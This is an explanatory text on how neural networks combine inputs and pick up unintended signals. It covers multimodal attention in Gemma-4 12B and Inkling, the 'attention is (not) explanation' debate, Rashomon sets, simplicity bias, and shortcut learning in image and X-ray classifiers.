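Designers can also make exceptions to the mask. In Gemma-4 12B, the tokens of one image can draw on each other in both directions, while audio tokens can draw only on earlier ones. A user's bug report on Hugging Face, *Gemma 4 12B Unified (encoder-free audio)*, suggests that this difference matters. The user made a text-to-speech clip of a Spanish sentence meaning "My lucky number is seventeen" and put meaningless filler before it to move it further into the sequence. The model's replies referred to the number when the clip started about 320 or 400 tokens in, but not at 560 or 800. The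 model had no trouble with an image at 800 tokens. When the user changed the mask so that audio tokens could draw on each other in both directions, the model largely understood the clip again, although its output became unstable in other ways. The user ran a compressed copy of the model on custom software, so the original may not have this fault. If it does, training left the model unable to use a connection that the mask always allowed.

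Sharing weights also restricts a network. If a pattern moves ten pixels to the right, a convolutional layer's response moves ten pixels to the right and otherwise stays the same, except near the image's edges. Training can't make such a layer detect a cat in the left half of a picture and ignore the same cat in the right half, though a dense layer could learn to do so. This suits photographs, where a cat may be anywhere, but it's a handicap on a printed form, where the top box always holds a name.

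Strides weaken this symmetry. In all the networks that Araujo and colleagues list, neighbouring results in the last layer correspond to positions 32 pixels apart in the image, so the symmetry is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Recurrent networks have a similar symmetry in time, so they can treat Saturday's electricity demand differently from Monday's only if the readings or the state contain something that distinguishes the days.

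### Why nobody can read the open connections from the weights

A plain network with three hidden layers of 100 units each is tiny by current standards, but it has a million paths from each input to the output, because a path can pass through any of the 100 units in each layer. Each path's contribution is the product of the four weights along it. If the network had no nonlinear function, the sum of these million products would be a single number that we could read like a regression coefficient.

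With ReLU, a path passes on a change only while all three of its units are above zero. If half the units in each layer are above zero, 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 paths are active, and another patient or photograph will activate a different set. The sum over all million paths may not describe any of these cases. A computer can quickly sum over the active paths for one input, which gives the gradient, but the result holds only for that input and small changes to it. Luo and colleagues had the same problem with convolutions and had to average each pixel's influence over many inputs.

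Some effects don't belong to any single input, even in a network small enough to work through by hand. The function called exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units are enough to compute it:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂),  *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1),  *output* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
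| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Raising *x*₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when *x*₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 when *x*₂ is 1. On average, neither input has an effect, but together they determine the output completely. Language has many milder cases. For example, the word "good" makes a film review more positive unless "not" comes before it.

A regression can also represent exclusive-or, as *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, if the designer adds a column for the product of the two inputs. But the designer has to add that column, and a reader can then see it. The 46 columns of the pneumonia table form 1,035 pairs, which a patient person could check. The 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph form 11.3 billion pairs, and effects can also involve three or more numbers.

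### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights are specific to each input and easy to display by shading the words of a sentence, so they seem to offer a way around this problem. Many papers have presented such pictures as explanations. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the shaded words were responsible for the predictions.

Most of their models had a recurrent network that processed the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer that took a weighted average of the network's outputs. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the change in the model's output when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention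 and the effects of deletion. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They attribute this to the recurrent network mixing information from different words before attention is applied. The vector at the position of "waste" may also contain information from the rest of the review, so a high weight there does not necessarily mean that the word "waste" itself was important.

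Jain and Wallace then kept a trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative review, the model had put a high weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 when classifying texts and 0.05 when answering questions. The difference in weights often came close to the maximum. One exception was when the model had detected diabetes from hospital discharge notes. Changing the weights then did change the prediction, probably because it depended on a few telltale words.

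Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, which doesn't show that any actual model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second doesn't refute the first.

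Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. A model that sorted news into world and business stories had an F1 score of 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with trained attention. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Changing the weights can be expected to have little effect on such a task, so they dropped it. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

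Next they trained complete rival models to match the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one rival reached an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original's 0.902, with clearly different attention. Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context:

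| Attention weights given to the simple network | F1, diabetes notes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a rival model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the most and the rival's did much worse, except on a fourth dataset, notes about anaemia, where the rival's did just as well. This suggests that ordinary training puts attention on words that are useful for the task, but it doesn't establish that the recurrent model's own prediction depended on those words. A word can be useful to a simple network while the recurrent model gets the same information elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the existence of rivals should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one true account of how a model reached its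 answer. They defend attention as one plausible explanation among several, a weaker claim than the one Jain and Wallace attacked.

Later work mostly asked when attention weights are informative. According to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), Vashishth and colleagues compared a range of language tasks and concluded that the weights do track importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a later overview that found that whether they do depends heavily on the task. Other researchers tried to improve the measure. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes one correction that accounts for the size of the vectors as well as their weights, since a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. It also reports that Bastings and Filippova asked, more bluntly, why anyone should rely on attention when methods designed to measure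 importance already exist.

A more recent experiment shows how little attention weights may reveal in a language model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models told not to use a certain word. Where the pull towards the word was strongest, its mention in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These averages don't show what in the network determined whether the model obeyed.

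### Where Gemma-4 12B and Inkling combine sound, images and text

The models in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer. A current transformer has dozens, and after the first few, each vector may contain information from many tokens. To find out where information goes, researchers have to compare or alter the vectors. In October 2026, Harwath and colleagues did both with Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, a 42-layer version of Inkling with 276 billion parameters. Neither has separate encoders, so their designs allow sound, images and text to mix from the start. In Gemma, a ten-second recording takes up 250 tokens, so it fits into one 1,024-token window along with a small image and a short text. Inputs too long for the window can still mix at layer 6, which uses global attention.

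The team ran 1,000 speech recordings through the models, each with a neutral text and a plain black-to-white image. It then repeated the runs with a text asking for a transcription or the speaker's emotion, with a real photograph in place of the plain image, or with both the text and the image changed. At every layer, the team compared the audio tokens' vectors with those from the neutral run, using a similarity score called CKA. The score is 1 when the two sets of vectors have the same internal pattern of similarities.

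In Gemma, similarity stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 and then declined gradually, so up to that point the model processed speech almost as if the text and image weren't there. Images gave much the same result. When the researchers ran 797 photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with 60 wrong ones, similarity stayed close to 1 until layer 12 and then dropped quickly. They didn't vary the audio in this test because the causal mask already prevents image tokens from drawing on later audio. In Inkling-Small, the audio vectors hardly changed with context until the last layer, apart from a small dip in similarity at layer 14. The image vectors became slightly sensitive to context after layer 10.

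High similarity doesn't prove that the remaining differences are unimportant. To test whether they matter, Harwath and colleagues used a form of *activation patching*, in which researchers replace some of a network's internal values with values from another run and see whether the output changes. If it does, later layers use something in the replaced values.

The researchers used OmniBench, 1,142 multiple-choice questions that each come with a picture and a recording and are designed to require both. For each item, they ran the question, the picture and the recording through the first layers separately, with padding in place of the other two so that every token kept its position. At a chosen layer, they combined the three sets of vectors and ran the remaining layers as usual. If the first layers normally passed important information between the inputs, accuracy should have dropped.

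When run normally, Inkling-Small answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and Gemma-4 12B answered 40.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Joining the inputs at any layer up to about the twelfth made little difference to accuracy. With 1,142 questions, chance alone can shift accuracy by a point or two, so a small loss could have gone undetected. Joining them later lowered Gemma's accuracy to the level of guessing and Inkling's to about 37%, which removed roughly a third of Inkling's margin over guessing.

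The drop in Inkling was puzzling because its audio and image vectors had barely responded to context. The team therefore compared vectors from the joint and separate runs for each type of token. The vectors for the sound, picture and question tokens stayed similar throughout, but those for the boundary tokens, which mark where one kind of input ends and the next begins, diverged sharply after layer 12. Harwath and colleagues conclude that Inkling-Small stores most of its combined information in the boundary tokens, which contain no sound or picture of their own. Their evidence for this location is a similarity score, so patching only the boundary tokens would test more directly whether the answers depend on them.

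During training, Gemma also learned to reproduce features that its designers had left out. The model receives raw sound, without the mel spectrogram that smaller models in its family use, yet by layer 3 its audio vectors match mel measurements with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Speech sounds are clearest in the vectors at layer 8 and individual words at layer 9, and from layer 10 the meaning of the whole sentence becomes steadily clearer. Encoders trained only on speech go through similar stages. The first 12 layers can also serve as an audio encoder, though not a very good one for detailed work. In a standard speech-recognition test, a system built on them got 9.6% of words wrong, compared with 3.6% for HuBERT Large, a much smaller dedicated encoder.

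Gemma-4 12B processes its inputs separately for a quarter of its depth, although the architecture doesn't require it. Harwath and colleagues suggest that the inputs mix only once their vectors are abstract enough, but they didn't test why training produces this arrangement. Training on other data might produce a different one.

Inkling's boundary tokens also make attention maps harder to interpret. A late layer may give most of its attention to the boundary token between the picture and the recording, and very little to the picture. The answer may still depend on the picture, through information that reached the boundary token many layers earlier, and the late layer's attention weights don't show which part of the picture that information came from.

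## Why does training settle on signals nobody chose?

Training determines which parts of the input a network uses and where it combines them. A *signal* is any regularity in the input that helps to predict the output, whether or not a person would name it. The loss function measures only how accurate the predictions are, so any signal that lowers the loss can end up controlling them.

A *core signal* is one the designer wants the model to use because it should keep predicting the output in new conditions. A *shortcut* predicts the output in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work. Suppose a model is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs are on water. The bird's shape is a core signal, while the water is a shortcut if the model will also be used on photographs of ducks on lawns. Such a difference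 between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a *distribution shift*.

### Two signals that fit equally well

Suppose a linear model predicts a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, from a shortcut *x*₁ = 3*y* and a core signal *x*₂ = *y*. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. On the training data this equals (3*w*₁ + *w*₂)*y*, so the squared loss is (1 − 3*w*₁ − *w*₂)² on every example.

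Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so *w*₁ grows three times as fast as *w*₂. With a step size of 0.01, the weights are 0.06 and 0.02 after one step and 0.108 and 0.036 after two. They approach 0.3 and 0.1, where the output is 0.9*y* + 0.1*y* = *y* and the loss is zero. The shortcut then supplies 90% of the output, nine times as much as the core signal, because the shortcut and its weight are each three times as large.

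If the shortcut reverses, so that *x*₁ = −3*y*, the output becomes −0.9*y* + 0.1*y* = −0.8*y*, which has the wrong sign in every case.

Weights of 0 and 1 would have fitted the training data just as well and stayed accurate after the reversal. Many other pairs also fit the training data, since the loss is zero wherever 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. All these models score equally well on ordinary test data, because developers usually obtain it by setting aside some of the original cases at random, and in those cases the shortcut still equals 3*y*.

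The starting weights determine which of these solutions training reaches. If they are −0.2 and 0.6, the output is zero for every training case, as it is when both weights are zero. Training then adds the same 0.3 and 0.1 and ends at 0.1 and 0.7.

| Weights on shortcut and core signal | Output on training and ordinary test data | Output when the shortcut reverses | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
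| 0.3 and 0.1 | *y* | −0.8*y* | 0% |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | *y* | 0.4*y* | 100% |
| 0 and 1 | *y* | *y* | 100% |

The weights also depend on the inputs' units. If the designer had divided the shortcut by three before training, gradient descent starting from zero would have given both signals a weight of 0.5, and the output after a reversal would have been zero.

### Formal definitions of a shortcut

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of a shortcut, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in earlier work. Some researchers call a signal a shortcut if it gives high accuracy on ordinary test data but fails under distribution shift, which is close to the meaning given above. Others require that its link to the label be non-causal. By that standard, a falling barometer is a shortcut for predicting storms because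 it doesn't cause them, even though it may predict them well. Still others mean a signal that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can disrupt, though such a signal may predict well for years if nobody tampers with the input.

Li and colleagues propose a definition that compares two signals in a particular model. For a task with two classes, they count as a signal any function of the input that takes exactly two values. A core signal has the same value for two inputs exactly when their labels are the same. To compare signals A and B, take all pairs of cases that differ in A but agree in B, and calculate

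*S*(A) = share of pairs to which the model gives the same answer − share of pairs with the same label

*S*(B) is the same quantity for pairs that differ in B but agree in A. Signal A is a shortcut relative to B if *S*(A) is less than *S*(B), and the shortcut bias is half the difference, (*S*(B) − *S*(A))/2.

Applying this to the two-signal example requires a dataset with both ordinary and reversed cases, and we use only the sign of each signal. The model with weights 0.3 and 0.1 gives different answers for two cases that differ only in the shortcut, although their labels are the same, so *S*(A) is −1. It gives the same answer for two cases that differ only in the core signal, although their labels differ, so *S*(B) is 1. Its shortcut bias is therefore 1, the maximum, while the model with weights 0 and 1 has a bias of 0. Neither bias is defined on the original training data, because the two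 signals never disagree there.

Li and colleagues prove that a core signal is never a shortcut, and that any model with some right and some wrong answers has at least one shortcut. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the model's own answers will generally qualify as the shortcut. They take two values, so they count as a signal under this definition. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that anyone could find a recognisable pattern, such as water, behind the errors.

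Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in use it carries none. This definition excludes the two-signal example, where *x*₂ alone determines the label and so *x*₁ adds nothing, but it would include a noisier version. For example, if reeds hide half of a bird, the water around it helps to identify the bird, as long as the photographs resemble the training data.

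### Underspecification

The noisy and noise-free versions fail for different reasons. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the noisy version a *structural* failure, because the most accurate model for the training conditions has to use the shortcut. Surgical ink around a suspicious mole is an example, since the doctor who drew it may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. The noise-free version is a case of *underspecification*, in which the same training procedure could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently under other conditions.

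Models trained in the same way can differ in how badly they fail, which suggests that not all failures are structural. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies were roughly ten points apart on the pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

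The seed explains this spread but not the 56-point drop in the average, which all the copies share. The experiment also doesn't identify the signals that made some copies more robust than others. It does show that ordinary test accuracy did not determine how robust a copy was, which matters in practice. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger image collection, did better on average, but its copies still varied. Thirty copies that differed only in their final training on ImageNet averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When the team greatly reduced the images' contrast, the average fell to 46.2% and the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points.

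### The Rashomon set

Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a *Rashomon set* for studying this effect. Researchers choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and the set contains every model in the class whose average loss is at most ε above the reference model's.

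In the two-signal example, if the class is the linear models, the reference is a model with zero loss and ε = 0.01, the set contains every pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) for which 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This includes (0.3, 0.1), (0, 1) and even (100, −299).

Fisher and colleagues then ask how much the models in the set can differ in their reliance on one variable. They scramble the variable, giving each case the value from another case, and divide the new loss by the old one. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles its loss. The lowest and highest ratios in the set show how little and how much a model can rely on the variable and still predict well. In the two-signal example the old loss is zero, so the ratio is undefined, but the new losses can still be compared. Scrambling the shortcut raises the average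 loss to 1.62 for the model with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and leaves it at zero for the model with weights of 0 and 1.

The range can also be narrow. For small decision trees, software can list every member of the Rashomon set. On one dataset in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), the same two variables were the most important in all the good trees, so the data were enough to determine which variables mattered most.

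Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so researchers sample it. According to *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), some vary the random seed, while others alter the values inside a trained network or change its last layer. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on three tables and two image collections. In each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the training examples, the units temporarily switched off during training (dropout), or all three.

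Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy in the pool, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases. The number of good models is therefore a poor measure of how different they are. Even when two networks gave the same answer, attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed, often picked out different inputs. Apicella and colleagues caution that different scores don't prove that the networks work differently inside. Sampling is also limited to models that ordinary training tends to produce. In the two-signal example, a thousand runs from weights near zero would all end near 0.3 and 0.1, and none would reveal that weights of 0 and 1 fit equally well.

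### Simplicity bias

In real networks, too, training reaches some possible solutions far more readily than others. In the two-signal example, training favors the larger signal. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, find that training also favors simpler signals. They define a signal's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs to reach the best accuracy the signal allows. The boundary needs one piece if the signal is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the signal's range.

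One of their datasets has 50 numbers per case. One number has the simple form and the other 49 have five bands, and any of the 50 is enough to determine the label. The team trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on it. Scrambling all 49 banded numbers had no effect on the networks' predictions, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. When the team removed the simple number before training, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they were able to learn the banded ones.

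The same happened with pictures made by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Pictures in one class had a zero above a car, and those in the other had a one above a truck. Four standard image networks scored 100% using only the digit, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

In another experiment, the simple signal predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while each complex signal always did. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple signal and scored about 95% on test data. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions. The resulting low training loss left little error for further training to correct, even though the networks had the capacity to learn a better solution.

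Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result. They assume a network with one hidden layer, small random starting weights, and an input containing one simple signal, one three-band signal and many numbers of pure noise. Gradient descent then gives the simple signal a large weight and leaves the three-band signal's weight close to its starting value. All their datasets are artificial, and they conjecture that the result extends to ordinary photographs. This is hard to test, partly because someone has to define the signals in a photograph before comparing their simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly artificial images because it lacked a general definition.

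### The neural tangent kernel

Another explanation concerns the speed at which a network learns each signal. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one case changes the output for another. If ∇*f*(*x*) is the list of changes in the output for case *x* that would follow from a small increase in each weight, the kernel is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

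As networks get wider, the kernel changes less during training, and in the limit of infinite width it stays fixed. The error on the training data then splits into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, and with squared loss each shrinks at its own rate:

error in pattern *i* at time *t* = exp(−ηλ*ᵢt*) × its initial error

Here η sets the speed of training, and λᵢ is the eigenvalue of pattern i. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear from the error first, so the network learns them first.

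The two-signal example shows this once we add exceptions by making the shortcut point the wrong way in 5% of training cases. For a linear model with two weights, the kernel is *x*₁*x*₁′ + *x*₂*x*₂′, which now has two patterns, with eigenvalues of about 9.83 and 0.17. The first consists almost entirely of the shortcut. With a step size of 0.01 and both weights starting at zero, the output after 20 steps is about 0.92*y* for ordinary cases and −0.63*y* for the exceptions, so the model is 95% accurate. The model needs about 160 steps to get the exceptions right. If training continues long enough, the shortcut's weight approaches 0 and the other weight approaches 1, but a designer who stops after 50 steps gets a model that relies on the shortcut.

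Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse a more general case. They assume a linear network and training data that form bell-shaped clusters, most of them dominated by the shortcut. They prove that signals from larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the clusters' centres are at similar distances from zero. These signals also keep more influence after training has finished. If the centres lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from zero, the final weight on the signal from cluster *k* is, apart from its sign,

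*wₖ* = π*ₖ* / (*V* + π*ₖ*)

where π*ₖ* is the share of cases in the cluster and *V* is the average variance within clusters. With *V* = 0.2, a cluster with 45% of the cases gets a weight of 0.69 and one with 5% gets 0.20. If the cases in each cluster were identical, *V* would be zero and both weights would be 1. So variation within clusters makes the imbalance permanent, whereas in the two-signal example with exceptions it was only temporary.

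Lim and colleagues then tested whether the pattern also holds for ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network. They used two datasets. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against water, and in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blonde hair, most blonde people are women. For each dataset they worked out a "shortcut label" that matched the network's test predictions better than the true label did. This label was also closer than the true label to the kernel's top eigenfunctions. They chose the label to match the predictions, so that match is weak evidence, but the match with the kernel supports the theory. The evidence is still only a correlation in two datasets, and the proofs don't cover networks like ResNet-18.

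Other features of training can change how much a network relies on a shortcut. On images of coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape the core signal, Li and colleagues found that a network learned colour first and shape later. Adding random noise to the images increased its reliance on colour, and using a smaller batch size (fewer examples in each training step) reduced it. Their explanation for the effect of batch size assumes that the network has separate parts for the shortcut and the core signal. This is a strong assumption, because many signals usually share the same weights in a network.

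### Is the problem specific to deep learning?

The two-signal model is a linear regression, so shortcuts don't require a deep network. D'Amour and colleagues give an even simpler example, a standard epidemic model with two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the duration of infection *D*. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and only this difference can be estimated from the case counts. A β of 0.3 per day with infections lasting 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with infections lasting 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data, but the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second.

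The same problem occurs in a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so analysts keep one from each group. Researchers made 1,000 models by choosing different representatives. All the models did about equally well on British test data, but their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on the British data and its accuracy on the other people was only 0.135.

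Tanaka and colleagues' models use 59 hand-made measurements of a mathematical function's shape to predict which of two algorithms will do better at finding its lowest point. Both algorithms only compare points to see which is lower, so stretching the function's heights without changing their order does not affect them. It does change 23 of the 59 measurements. A neural network that used all 59 explained 85% of the variation in results on ordinary test functions and 23% on stretched ones. With either of two common decision-tree methods, the figure fell from 83% to 17%.

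These results answer part of the objection. Shortcuts come from fitting a model to data in which several signals predict the output, and any flexible enough method can pick them up. But Tanaka and colleagues could work out from the definitions of their 59 measurements which 36 would survive stretching. A network given only those 36 explained 45% of the variation on both sets, though partly because the test functions were variants of the 24 used in training. No method worked on entirely new functions. Caruana and colleagues could likewise ask a doctor about each of the 46 columns in the pneumonia table.

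A raw image offers far more candidate signals. A 224 × 224 image contains 635 million different rectangles, and the average brightness of each is a candidate, before we count colours, textures, shapes or combinations of these. Some will match the labels by accident. Suppose the labels of 100 pictures were coin tosses, and we turned each rectangle's brightness into a yes-or-no prediction with a fixed threshold. Any one prediction would have about three chances in ten million of being right for at least 75 pictures. Among 46 such predictions we would almost certainly find none that accurate, but among 635 million we should expect about 180, many of them from overlapping rectangles. More training pictures would remove most of these accidental matches, but not the link between ducks and the water behind them, which comes from how people collected the photographs.

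Raw arrays also rule out rescaling as a simple remedy. Statisticians routinely rescale the columns of a table, and dividing the shortcut by three put it on equal terms with the core signal. But if ten pixels all equal *y* in training, nine showing water and one showing the bird, they already have the same scale. Gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of 0.1, so the water again supplies 90% of the output, because it covers nine times the area. Balancing the two signals would require knowing which pixels show water, and these differ between photographs.

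A test set in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label would reveal that the model relies on it. Because images don't come with a list of signals to check, someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can build such a test set.

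## What have image models been found to rely on?

Researchers have found shortcuts in image models by testing them on pictures from a new source, such as another hospital, by drawing heatmaps, and by intervening. A heatmap colours each part of a picture by its estimated contribution to the prediction. In an intervention, researchers change one thing in a picture or in the training data and measure the effect on the output. Interventions give the strongest evidence, because accuracy can drop at a new hospital for many reasons, such as sicker patients or different labelling, and a heatmap is only an estimate.

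Other studies test whether information is present, such as which hospital took an X-ray, by training a model to recover it from the picture or from another network's internal values. If the model succeeds, that doesn't prove that a network's predictions use the information. For example, a network that recognises dogs may also encode the weather in the photograph without the weather affecting its predictions.

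### Marks and backgrounds

One of the best-known shortcuts is a classifier's use of a copyright tag to recognise horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that works from hand-designed features. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. The two models were compared on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag.

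When the team cut out the tag, the classifier's support for "horse" weakened greatly. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The model that relied on this famous shortcut used hand-designed features. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output.

The deep network relied on a different cue, the padding around photographs of aeroplanes. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. They noticed nothing wrong when they inspected heatmaps one by one, but software that grouped similar heatmaps revealed a set of aeroplane pictures in which the padding seemed to matter. They confirmed this by padding the pictures in another way, which strongly affected the network's output.

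### Traces of the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A convolutional network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

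When the team scored the model on each training hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Recognising the hospital helps to rank patients only when they come from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections and only 20% of the other X-rays, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

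Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from each of these two places. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Zech and colleagues also divided the network's last layer into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. They conclude that signs of the hospital are spread over most of the image. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because each region's result can also depend on pixels far outside it, including the token.

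Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia detectors use which hospital an image came from. They drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
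| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did at the hospitals that supplied the training data. This is strong evidence that the networks used which hospital an image came from. The drop in Indiana is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

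Training on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department ones without error. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department.

The first COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt detectors like those several groups had published. The 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection of figures from papers and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources therefore separated positive from negative cases perfectly.

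On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the detectors lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so differences in labelling were not the main cause.

Heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers for left and right. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase of about a millionfold in the odds. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the upper corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These interventions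 show that the detectors used both the markers and the shoulder position, but the figures come from individual images and don't measure how often these features determined the prediction.

Testing a model on data from a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut that is also present there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data too, so some of the accuracy the model kept on that data may have come from a shortcut.

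*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one shortcut. In COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither difference, though they could contain other shortcuts that the networks don't test for.

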